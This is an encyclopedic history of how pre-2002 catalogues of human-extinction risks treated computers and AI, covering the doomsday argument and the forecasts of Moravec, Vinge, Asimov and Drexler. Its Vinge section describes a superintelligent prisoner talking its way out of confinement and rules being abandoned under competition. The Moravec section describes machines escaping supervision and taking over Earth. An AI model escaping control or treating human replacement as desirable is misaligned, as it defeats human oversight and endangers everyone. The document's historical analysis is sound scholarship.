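# Artificial intelligence in catalogues of human extinction risks before 2002

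## What an extinction catalogue was, and the doomsday argument behind it

An extinction catalogue is a text that lists several possible causes of human extinction and compares them. Only a handful of writers produced one before 2002. The science writer and novelist Isaac Asimov published one in 1979, and the engineer Eric Drexler surveyed the dangers of coming technologies in 1986. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996. The American magazine *Discover* printed a list in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom ranked the threats in an academic paper in 2001. Most of these catalogues included computers or robots alongside nuclear war, pollution and disease. Apart from some false alarms in missile-warning systems, little had yet happened to justify including them, so the entries mainly show what educated people expected computers to become.

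### Catalogues, warnings and survivors

Leslie's list is an example of an extinction catalogue. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, copied out its headings in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review for *Times Higher Education*. Seven are risks that Leslie thought people already recognised, running from nuclear war to disease. Seven more are natural disasters, such as volcanic eruptions or a nearby supernova. Nine are man-made, including "disasters connected with computers", which comes just after nanotechnology (the building of microscopic machines). The natural and man-made groups both end with "something-we-know-not-what". Leslie then adds some dangers from philosophy, including pessimism of Schopenhauer's kind.

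Warnings about a single danger are older than catalogues. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the study of extinction risks, describe the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists said that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Unlike someone warning of one danger, a cataloguer has to compare dangers as well as show that they are real, and so has to judge computers and hydrogen bombs by the same measure. Beard and Torres name Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* as the first book-length non-fiction attempt at such a catalogue, although Routledge advertised Leslie's book, published seventeen years later, as the first comprehensive survey.

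Human extinction means the end of the species, with nobody left to rebuild. Even an enormous disaster can fall far short of that. *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), an essay written to accompany the book, mentions myxomatosis, a rabbit disease that killed all but two in every 1,000 infected animals when it first reached Australia, and asks whether something like it might soon hit humans. The world then had about 5.7 billion people. If a plague that deadly infected all of them, roughly 11 million would survive, so it would be an unprecedented catastrophe but not extinction.

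Bracewell largely dismissed the distinction between human extinction and lesser disasters. He wrote that famine, epidemic and war were already causing "mini-extinctions", and he expected some societies to sink almost to Stone Age conditions, "except that there will be plenty of scrap metal". Such disasters may be a more useful concern for governments, but they are a different subject from human extinction. Bostrom's later term, "existential risk", is broader than extinction because it also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

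### Four machine dangers

The catalogues mix together four ways in which machines might end the human race.

*Computer failure* is harm from ordinary computers that malfunction or that people trust too far, and it does not require an intelligent machine. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) worried about critical systems that "break down or otherwise fail to meet our intentions", above all in the command of nuclear weapons. Between November 1979 and June 1980, American early-warning computers had already produced several false warnings of an all-out Soviet attack. One of them began when a technician loaded a training tape, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*

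*Machine replacement* is the displacement of all humans by more capable machines, through competition, by design or with human consent. Leslie reported that several people working on artificial intelligence thought it might be good for computers to replace everyone, because computers could be smarter, happier and longer-lived. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this.

In a *robot revolt*, robots turn on their makers and take power by force, as the manufactured workers do in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* A *badly programmed superintelligence* is a machine far cleverer than humans that destroys them in pursuit of a goal its makers gave it by mistake. For example, a machine instructed to eliminate disease might kill the patients, without any hostility towards them, because that is the surest way to carry out the instruction.

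The differences matter because the remedies have little in common. A second human check on every missile alert is a good safeguard against computer failure, but it would not stop people who want machines to inherit the Earth.

Writers of the period used "computers", "robots" and "artificial intelligence" loosely for all four. Leslie's heading is "computers", and within one short passage of the 1996 essay the word covers both the systems that control nuclear weapons and the machines that might supplant humanity. It also covers the tiny controllers inside "grey goo", runaway self-replicating microscopic machines that consume the living world. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, preferred "robotics". The fear is older than any of these words in their modern sense. Beard and Torres find the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines in an essay that Samuel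 Butler wrote in 1863. Counting how often "robot" or "computer" appears in a catalogue therefore reveals little. One has to look at the mechanism the author had in mind, and some authors had none.

### The doomsday argument

Leslie came to the subject through an argument about probability that originated with the British cosmologist Brandon Carter. In the early 1970s Carter had formulated the anthropic principle, which holds that observers can find themselves only in places and times that permit observers, and must allow for that bias when they generalise from what they see. In the early 1980s he noticed that similar reasoning had an unpleasant consequence for the future of humanity, but he did not publish it. Leslie heard rumours of the idea from the physicist Frank Tipler, set it out in print in 1989 and became its most prolific advocate. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, arrived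 at a version independently and published it in 1993. *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), gives this history.

Bostrom's short introduction, *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, builds the case from a thought experiment with a hundred numbered cubicles. A fair coin decides how many people will exist. If it lands heads, every cubicle holds one person, and if it lands tails, only cubicles 1 to 10 do. An occupant who knows this, but has seen neither the coin nor her own number, should think heads and tails equally likely. She then opens the door and sees that she is in cubicle 7. Her chance of being there was one in ten if the coin landed tails and one in a hundred if it landed heads. That makes the number 7 ten times as likely on tails, so she should now put the probability of tails at about 91 per cent.

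Her reasoning depends on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that a person should reason as if she were a random draw from all observers. If that assumption holds, the same steps apply to the human race. Each person has a birth rank instead of a cubicle number, which is their position in the sequence of all humans who ever live. For people alive around 2000, that rank is about 60 billion. If 200 billion people will ever live under early extinction and 20 trillion under late extinction, a random draw is a hundred times as likely to land on our rank if extinction comes early.

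Now suppose that a sober look at the known dangers puts early extinction at 1 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weights each possibility by how well it predicts what we observe:

$$P(\text{early}\mid\text{our rank})=\frac{100\times 0.01}{100\times 0.01+1\times 0.99}=\frac{1}{1.99}\approx 0.50$$

The doomsday argument can raise a 1 per cent risk of early extinction to 50 per cent. Bostrom starts from 5 per cent, assumes that a thousand times as many people will ever live if extinction comes late as if it comes early, and ends at about 98 per cent. Leslie's own estimate of the risk over the next five centuries rose less, from about 5 per cent to 40 per cent.

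Leslie insisted that the argument shifts the probability of doom but does not prove it. Someone who begins almost certain that humanity will last can accept the argument and remain fairly confident. Few future births also need not mean a sudden end. Carter (2004), in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, concluded that human numbers will either fall in some catastrophe fairly soon or decline gradually, and that a gradual decline would have to start even sooner but could be relatively prolonged. A small population that survived for a very long time would also fit the arithmetic.

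The main objection is that existing at all is evidence for a large total population. If a long-lived human race contains a hundred times as many people, there are a hundred times as many chances to be one of them. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, shows that this increase exactly cancels the doomsday shift. In the worked example, the risk returns to 1 per cent.

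The dispute continues. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) describe a problem for each side. Counting one's own existence as evidence favours any theory on which the universe contains a great many people, even before any astronomical observation. Treating oneself as a random draw requires deciding which beings were in the draw, and the answer can depend on that choice. In *Apocalypse not just now*, a review of Leslie's book in the London Review of Books, Mark Greenberg rejected the random draw itself. He argued that nobody has picked us, or could pick us, by a method that gave every past and future human an equal chance. Bostrom carefully defended the doomsday argument against bad objections but thought that it ultimately fails.

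### Why the argument called for a list

The doomsday argument doesn't explain every catalogue. Asimov's book came out before Carter had the idea, and Drexler's came out before Leslie published it. Leslie, though, almost had to list the dangers, and a comparison with Gott shows why.

Gott's version of the argument does not require a list of threats. He assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life, which implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that its remaining life will be between one thirty-ninth and thirty-nine times its current age. Taking the human species to be 200,000 years old, he gave it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Bostrom thought this was plainly a mistake, since a man who has explosives in his truck and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not forecast its future from its age. In Leslie's version, what people know about particular dangers goes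 into the starting probability, 1 per cent in the worked example, which one estimates by going through the threats.

*The End of the World* begins with war, pollution and disease, then covers other dangers, followed by a chapter on judging the risks. The doomsday argument has its own chapters later, the fifth and sixth. The book only loosely connects its list of dangers to a probability of extinction. Bracewell pointed out that anyone with a probability for each danger can calculate a combined risk year by year, as actuaries do, and complained that Leslie had merely reported what he felt inclined to say. Leslie himself called his starting figure a "guesstimate".

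An inventory also had a practical use, because a smaller starting risk gives a smaller final one. If the starting risk in the example is halved from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the final risk falls from about 50 per cent to about 33 per cent. The *Primer* likewise says that work to reduce the chance of nanotechnology being abused raises humanity's life expectancy, even if one fully accepts the doomsday argument.

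The doomsday argument does not help identify the most likely cause of extinction. Greenberg observed that it relies on nothing peculiar to our present situation and would give the same result at any point in human history. It multiplies every part of the starting risk by the same factor. Suppose the 1 per cent consists of 0.6 for nuclear war, 0.3 for disease and 0.1 for machines, and that each would end the race at about the same date. After the shift, the figures are roughly 30, 15 and 5 per cent. The estimated risk from machines is far higher than before, but they are still one-sixth as likely as nuclear war to be the cause.

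The doomsday argument may not raise the probability of machine replacement by the full amount. The *Primer* concedes that if humans soon evolve into a vastly more advanced species, it is unclear whether those successors belong in the draw. The same doubt applies to computers that replace people. If they are conscious and count as observers, a world in which they replace us could contain trillions of observers. We would be very early among them, so the argument would make that future less likely. Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, and unconscious computers would not be in the draw. This uncertainty could lower the probability of machine replacement relative to that of nuclear war, but could not raise it.

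People who used the doomsday argument drew up quite different lists. The *Primer* includes self-replicating nanomachines among its examples, but not thinking machines. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, included "computers replacing humans entirely". In *'Doom soon' scenarios*, Leslie (2002) restated Carter's reasoning and examined three dangers: pollution, biological warfare and a vacuum disaster, in which a physics experiment tips empty space into a lower-energy state that spreads and destroys everything. He judged biological warfare the most likely cause of extinction and did not mention computers. The reasons for listing machines, or ranking them high, came mostly from the predictions of people who worked with computers, rather than from the doomsday argument.

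## The technical forecasts the catalogues relied on: Moravec and Vinge

The catalogues of the 1990s relied mainly on Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge for their forecasts about machines. Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in his book *Mind Children* (1988) when machines would equal people. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, told a NASA symposium in March 1993 that the human era would probably end within a few decades. Both expected machines to replace people, but Moravec approved of the change and described it as lasting decades, while Vinge feared it and thought it might take days.

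### Measuring the brain by the retina

Moravec came to forecasting after spending most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to find its way across a room. By 1979 he had one that reached its goal three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet, according to Platt's 1995 *Wired* profile, *Superhumanism*. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that existing machines were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled concluding that computers were too slow, because they could not manage even simple vision in real time.

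To find out how much faster they would have to be, he needed a piece of the nervous system whose work he could compare with a program's. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement much as robot vision programs do. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article of 1999, reckoned that the retina watches about a million small regions of the image and makes about ten detections a second in each. An efficient program needs at least 100 computer instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

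$$10^{6}\times 10\times 100=10^{9}\ \text{instructions per second.}$$

The image-processing tissue in a retina weighs about 0.02 grams and a brain about 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much. Scaling up gives

$$10^{9}\times 75{,}000=7.5\times 10^{13}\ \text{instructions per second,}$$

which Moravec rounded to 100 trillion. He usually counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so his figure for a brain is 100 million MIPS. The best desktop computers of 1999 reached about 1,000 MIPS, which on his scale made them the equal of a guppy.

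The weak point of the estimate is the scaling from retina to brain. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had also started from the retina but scaled by the number of nerve cells, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the brain. In *Robot* (1999), he scaled by volume instead, because brain cells tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the estimate grew tenfold.

Moravec had published the newer calculation in a journal article, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), and the journal printed readers' objections with his replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised. From a rough count of the signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex, he estimated 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec agreed that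 the retina was untypical. He would have used another structure if he had a program to compare it with, and he thought his estimate could be either too high or too low.

Chess provided a rough check on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves at a rate that Moravec equated with 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at a thirtieth of its full efficiency on a problem as unnatural to it as chess. He may have been right, but a tenth or a thousandth would also have been plausible, and he had no measurement to decide between them.

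### Dates and robot generations

Moravec based the dates on the falling price of computing. He plotted the power and cost of 150 computers built since 1900. The power that a given sum would buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year in the late 1990s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but nobody was likely to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. So he based his forecast on when enough power would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He was more cautious in the 1999 article, where he allowed 30 or 40 years to close a millionfold gap between a typical personal computer and a brain, although twenty annual doublings would have been enough.

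With growth this fast, the disputed brain estimate has little effect on the date. If a brain does ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the hardware arrives three to seven years later, depending on the doubling time. Even Sandberg's figure would delay it by only seven to thirteen years. The forecast depended far more on the assumptions that prices would keep falling and that speed was what robots lacked.

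On prices, Moravec discounted warnings in 1996 that miniaturisation was ending, because experienced engineers had said the same in the mid-1970s and progress had then sped up. On speed, Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, argued that the computers available to artificial intelligence researchers had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because the money for each machine shrank as fast as the machines improved. When the power began to rise, programs started to read text and recognise speech, and in October 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle crossed the United States, steering itself more than 95 per cent of the way. If he was right, the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s were no guide to the next forty years.

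Moravec's own forecasting record is less reassuring. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the necessary computer in about ten years. By the end of the decade his estimate was twenty years. In 1988 it was forty, and in 1999 it was still about forty, which put the date at 2040. The first two forecasts did not strictly fail, because they assumed a crash programme that no government funded, but the predicted date was no closer in 1999 than it had been in 1974.

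Moravec expected robots to retrace the evolution of animal minds, because seeing and moving had proved much harder to program than logic or chess. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he divided this development into four generations. In 1999 he kept the same generations but raised the computing power he assigned to each.

| Generation | New ability | Date given in 1993 | MIPS in the 1993 article | MIPS in the 1999 article |
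|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moving about and handling objects | 2000–2010 | 1,000 (reptile) | 5,000 (lizard) |
| Second | Learning from success and failure | 2010–2020 | 30,000 (mammal) | 100,000 (mouse) |
| Third | Modelling the world | 2020–2030 | 1 million (primate) | 5 million (monkey) |
| Fourth | Reasoning | 2030–2040 | 3 million (human) | 100 million (human) |

Moravec's power figures are loose, since the human-class robot he described in 1993 has less than a third of the computing power he then attributed to a brain. The abilities he gave each generation are more informative. A first-generation robot would clean a floor but could not cope with anything its program had left out, and he gave it "the personality of a washing machine". Second-generation robots would gradually improve, because their programs would reward or punish them for results. The third generation would rehearse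 a job in simulation before trying it. The fourth would add reasoning, and could accept an order as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". Robots that could carry out the last order would design their own successors and no longer need human engineers.

### Why Moravec welcomed his successors

Moravec expected the first social consequence to be unemployment. Robots would do all productive work, and the whole human race would retire on taxes from robot-run companies. People would keep the vote and deny it to machines. They would also build company law into each corporate mind, in a form modelled on the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, so that the companies would not want to cheat. Law-abiding companies would band together against any rogue company. Humans could turn themselves into powerful machines only if they gave up their legal standing as people and left the Earth.

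Moravec did not expect this comfortable retirement to last. Companies would move dangerous research into space, and when a parent firm on Earth failed, its space division would carry on without supervision. Moravec told Platt the result would be "superintelligent wildlife". Free to redesign themselves, these machines would surpass the ones on Earth and eventually want the planet for their own purposes. He did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

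He was cheerful about it for several reasons, chiefly that he regarded the robots as offspring. He expected them to begin with human knowledge and goals, and told Platt that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Casti (1999), in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, a review of *Robot* for *Nature*, quoted his phrase "children of our minds" and called the view startling. Moravec was blunter in *Mind Children*, where he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and added that what awaits us is not oblivion.

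Moravec thought people could also join their machine successors by becoming uploads. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one layer at a time, until the mind runs entirely on the machine. Moravec thought human bodies were poorly suited to thinking, because a scientist has only just begun to understand things when the brain starts to deteriorate. He expected the machines to take a historical interest in their human ancestors, including those who had not uploaded, and to recreate them in simulation.

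Another of his reasons was that machine replacement offered insurance against the other dangers in extinction catalogues. Ice ages, an unstable sun, incurable diseases or a large comet might make the Earth uninhabitable, and Moravec told Platt that sooner or later something would come along "that we cannot deal with". He thought beings that had changed themselves fundamentally could survive it.

The comparison with children holds only if the machines keep human values while they repeatedly redesign themselves, and Moravec's own account gives grounds for doubt. In 1993 he wrote that the built-in laws would lose significance once companies were far from human voters. He hoped decency would survive anyway, because long-lived beings that trade with one another need good reputations. But reputation matters among parties who can do something for each other, and he also expected that anyone who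 failed to keep up in space, including humans who left Earth too late, would probably be "eaten".

### Vinge's runaway

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge was more confident that one of these routes would succeed because there were several.

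The prediction of what would follow came from an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

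Vinge adopted this reasoning and added a claim about speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental experiments even faster would open a gap like the one between humans and animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years might come in the next century, and the decisive change might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He called this change a singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the world no longer apply. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in conversation decades earlier, but apparently about ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential.

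Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Platt had remarked to him that enthusiasts had been promising as much for the previous thirty, so he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he relied on Moravec. At a workshop in August 1992, most of the participants had accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range is almost the same. Yet he also thought that the software would need many false starts, and that self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. His dates leave little time for that. The two forecasts are also not independent, since both rest partly on the same comparison between a retina and a vision program.

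### Confinement, tools and extinction

Vinge thought Good did not draw the most disturbing conclusion. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

Drexler had proposed physically confining such machines or binding them with strict rules while people examined their results. Vinge rejected both. Against confinement, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner gets a year of thought for every half minute of theirs. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of its own time the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He called a human-like mind running this fast weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, as a human differs from a dog, and no amount of extra speed would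 give a dog human insight. The thought experiment shows that jailers cannot hope to out-think such a prisoner, but it doesn't follow that every piece of advice must be a way out, and Vinge did not discuss jailers who refuse any advice they cannot check.

Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, so people competing with one another would choose the dangerous version. He expected bans to fail for the same reason, because every advance in automation brings such large military and commercial advantages that a country forbidding it would only ensure that another got it first.

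"The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", Vinge wrote, and he borrowed Drexler's remark that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. He found other outcomes more frightening. Just as people use animals in many ways, a superhuman civilisation might keep minds of roughly human ability for its lesser jobs, and some of these minds might be so single-minded that we would now call them insane. Vinge described in detail how people might lose control, but he did not explain why the machines would kill anyone and wrote almost nothing about how people might then die out.

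In *Technological Singularity*, a later version of the essay, Vinge (1993) hoped that humans might become their own successors and treat unaltered humans kindly. He had considered merging people with computers as a safer route, but was unsure it would be safer. Millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, he reasoned, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced person. Even the best outcome troubled him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to grow until it had little in common with the person it once was.

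Vinge and Moravec were closer than their tones suggest. Both thought competition made the change unstoppable, and both hoped that people could take part in it. Platt records Vinge saying that Moravec went beyond the wildest extremes of other technological optimists, and adding that he meant it as praise. But Moravec trusted voters and built-in laws to keep the machines obedient for a long time, while Vinge expected competition to strip such laws away. Moravec came close to Vinge's position when Platt objected that policing rogue companies meant adding a second set of rules to rescue the first. He conceded that the system was unstable and that everything would depend on how people designed it.

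### Objections to the forecasts

The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He objected that Moravec treated a disputed philosophical position as settled. Penrose distinguished three positions. The first, often called strong AI, is that thinking is computation and any machine that carries out the right computation is conscious. The second, which he associated with the philosopher John Searle, is that a computer could imitate everything a brain does without being conscious. The third, his own, is that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce, so computers will never have genuine understanding however fast they become.

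Only Penrose's own position, if correct, would rule out the forecast. If Searle is right, computers could still overtake people, perhaps even within Moravec's forty years. Penrose called that prospect dismal because insentient robots would then rule the planet. A lack of consciousness alone would therefore not make machine replacement less likely, but it would make it worse, since nobody would be left to enjoy the result.

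In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec answered by proposing a test. If brains have some ability that computers lack, researchers will one day find particular human or animal skills that robots cannot acquire even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. He saw no evidence of such a skill. Vinge took Penrose's objection seriously and wrote that, if it were correct, hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because no machine could take over the increasingly complex work of design. In 2004 Moravec was still reporting rapid progress. Virginia Tech had just linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that performed more than ten trillion operations a second.

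That machine is also a problem for Moravec. His figure for a human brain in *Mind Children* was ten trillion, yet no human-like mind appeared on the machine. He explained that roboticists could not get time on such computers. The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested another explanation. He pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they knew computing power limited them. Other fields might be limited by how much a program knows, in which case faster hardware would not help much. Moravec replied that intuition needs both enormous speed and enormous stores of knowledge, and that commercial robots would gather the knowledge. The reply is reasonable, but it means that his hardware curve predicts only when machines will have the speed.

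Good's argument shows that a sufficiently clever machine could improve on itself, but not how fast. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and doubles the machine's speed of work. If each later redesign is equally hard, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. If each redesign is instead twice as hard as the last, every one takes two years and there is no explosion. Vinge assumed something like the first case. Easy improvements usually come first, which favours the second case, and a machine that thinks fast must still wait for experiments and factories. This objection weakens the case for an abrupt change, but does not affect whether superhuman machines are possible.

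### From a date to a probability

At the end of 2026, four years remain in Vinge's window and fourteen until Moravec's 2040. The general-purpose household robot that Moravec expected by 2010 did not arrive on time, and machines have progressed much further in reasoning than in housework. Some people still hope to join the machines. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports that a Silicon Valley host told dinner guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

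A cataloguer could take a rough date from these forecasts, and a mechanism by which machines might displace people. Estimating the probability of extinction would require the chance that such machines appear, the chance that they escape control if they do, and the chance that no humans survive if they escape. Moravec and Vinge offered evidence about the first, arguments about the second, and little beyond analogy about the third.

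Moravec once told Platt that his projection of the future was at least 50 per cent probable. He illustrated the projection with European unemployment, so he may have meant only the end of human work. The figure does not follow from the retina calculation. If it covered his whole projection, someone who accepted it and counted only biological humans would have to rate extinction at 50 per cent or more. Moravec counted the robots as descendants, so he denied that the outcome would be an extinction at all.

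Vinge never gave a numerical probability of extinction. In a later lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005), he warned against trusting any extrapolated trend or any single grand projection, including his own. He still thought the singularity was likely, but he called it "the most likely of the non-disasters" and referred his audience to a book by the astronomer Martin Rees for the deadly disasters.

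## Surveys by a science writer and an engineer: Asimov in 1979 and Drexler in 1986

Two surveys of the dangers facing humanity discussed machines before Moravec's *Mind Children* and Vinge's NASA talk. Isaac Asimov included computers in *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979 but expected them to become humanity's partners. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), counted thinking machines among the basic threats to life on Earth, in a book mostly about nanotechnology.

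### Asimov's five classes

In *A Choice of Catastrophes*, Asimov sorted catastrophes by how much they would destroy. Kirkus Reviews described this scheme in its review of the book and highlighted the events he thought most likely or most pressing.

| Class | What it destroys | Main examples | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The universe | Collapse of the universe | Billions of years |
| Second | The solar system | The Sun swelling into a red giant | Seven billion years |
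| Third | The Earth as a home for life | A new ice age, or melting ice and floods | Several thousand years |
| Fourth | The human race | Thermonuclear war | A present danger |
| Fifth | Civilisation, leaving a few survivors | Overpopulation, pollution, exhausted resources | A present danger |

Only the first four classes would cause human extinction. Much of the book introduces the science behind them. The contents list of the Spanish edition, Asimov's *Las Amenazas de Nuestro Mundo*, begins with the Norse myth of Ragnarok and other religious expectations of the end of the world, then turns to the laws of thermodynamics, black holes and collisions with the Sun.

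Asimov's classes run from the least urgent to the most urgent. In *Catastrophes*, his companion anthology of stories, he told readers that the scope would steadily shrink and the danger steadily grow as they went through the classes. The end of the universe comes first because it is the largest event, although nobody alive needs to worry about it.

Computers come at the far end of this scale, as the last topic of the last chapter, "The Dangers of Victory", which is about the trouble that human success might bring. They follow population, education and technology. Their position shows only that Asimov classed them under the smallest kind of catastrophe. The space he gave them better indicates how much they worried him, and a LibraryThing reviewer of *A Choice of Catastrophes* remarks that he covered computerisation "briefly".

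### Why Asimov was not alarmed by computers

Asimov considered the danger that machines would replace humans. By his own definitions, this belongs in the fourth class, because it would end the human species but not other life. He discussed it in the fifth, however, among the problems that a successful civilisation creates for itself.

He did not expect it to happen, because he thought human and computer intelligence were different in kind. Computers were fast and accurate at calculation, while people were good at insight and imagination, so he expected the two to achieve more together than either could alone.

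Others had already proposed and disputed such a partnership. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a 1978 essay in Time, the astronomer Robert Jastrow described the version proposed by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College and a computing pioneer. Kemeny imagined two species that could not survive without each other. People would provide the computers with electricity and spare parts and arrange for their reproduction, and the computers would look after society and the economy. Jastrow thought the partnership would be short, because computers were improving very quickly and human brains were hardly changing.

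Jastrow's objection applies equally to Asimov. The partnership between people and computers would last only while computers remained poor at what people do well. They were very poor at it in 1979, but later computers might not be. If computers also acquired insight and imagination, people could contribute only maintenance, and machines might learn to do that too.

Asimov also told an interviewer that he did not see robots as monsters that would destroy their creators, because he assumed that people clever enough to build robots would also know enough to build in safeguards. He then said that when machines became intelligent enough to replace us, he thought they should, and he compared this with earlier replacements in evolution. His view is close to Moravec's attitude towards his mechanical "children". Asimov was thus calm about computers partly because he predicted that they would not replace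 people, and partly because he was willing to accept it if they did.

Asimov was willing to frighten his readers, but with dangers other than computers. Patterson (2024), in *Science Fiction Writers*, reprints an answer he gave to Charles Platt, the journalist who later interviewed Moravec, for a book published in 1980. Asimov put the chance of reaching the twenty-first century as a working civilisation at "less than fifty percent but greater than zero". He said that several dangers were each enough to ruin us, and he put population first. Asimov's own 1979 book is more hopeful, and Kirkus Reviews found its optimism strained, but it also treats population as an urgent problem.

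### Drexler's replicating machines

*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) describes the coming age of nanotechnology. Its central device is the assembler, a microscopic machine that would build objects atom by atom, directed by an equally tiny computer. Most of the book is about the benefits, such as machines that repair the body from inside or remove pollutants from the air. The eleventh chapter, "Engines of Destruction", covers the dangers. Drexler begins it by stating that replicating assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

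A replicating assembler is one that can build copies of itself. Drexler imagined one floating in a bottle of chemicals and taking 1,000 seconds to make a copy. Each copy then starts making copies, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, which gives

$$2^{36}\approx 6.9\times 10^{10},$$

or nearly 69 billion machines. At that rate they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two days. Of course the chemicals would run out long before, as Drexler pointed out. The danger arises if a replicator can live on ordinary organic matter, because then the living world is the bottle.

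Drexler argued that such a machine could outcompete living things. Evolution has confined life to one kind of machinery, based on DNA and proteins, whereas engineers could use better parts. He compared this with the first transistor computers, which soon outperformed the best vacuum-tube machines. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days.

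This is the origin of the grey goo scenario. Drexler wrote that people who followed nanotechnology already called it the "gray goo problem", although later writers usually credit him with the name. The goo need not be grey or sticky, but he liked the term because it conveyed that the winners of an evolutionary contest could be worthless and less admirable than a single species of crabgrass.

The comparison with transistors is weaker than it looks, because a transistor computer did not have to find food, survive the weather or escape being eaten, and bacteria have had billions of years to become good at all three. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, also calculated in 2000 that fast-spreading replicators would give off enough heat to be detected, and that a version slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some twenty months to consume the living world. That might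 leave time for a response if one had been prepared. Drexler did not think an accident was inevitable. He proposed developing assemblers in tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anything broke the seal.

### The threat from thinking machines

Drexler followed the passage on replicators with one on artificial intelligence that had the same structure. He argued that evolution has left the brain with slow components and that engineers can use faster ones. In an earlier chapter he had written that nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second and electronic signals about a million times faster. He crudely estimated from this that an electronic device built like a brain would think about a million times as fast. Vinge later used the same ratio for his imprisoned machine.

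Drexler's calculation, unlike Moravec's, gives no date. It shows only how much faster the same structure would run in better materials, and it assumes that engineers know what structure to build. Drexler thought they might learn enough by studying the brain, and he expected machines to surpass people within a few decades.

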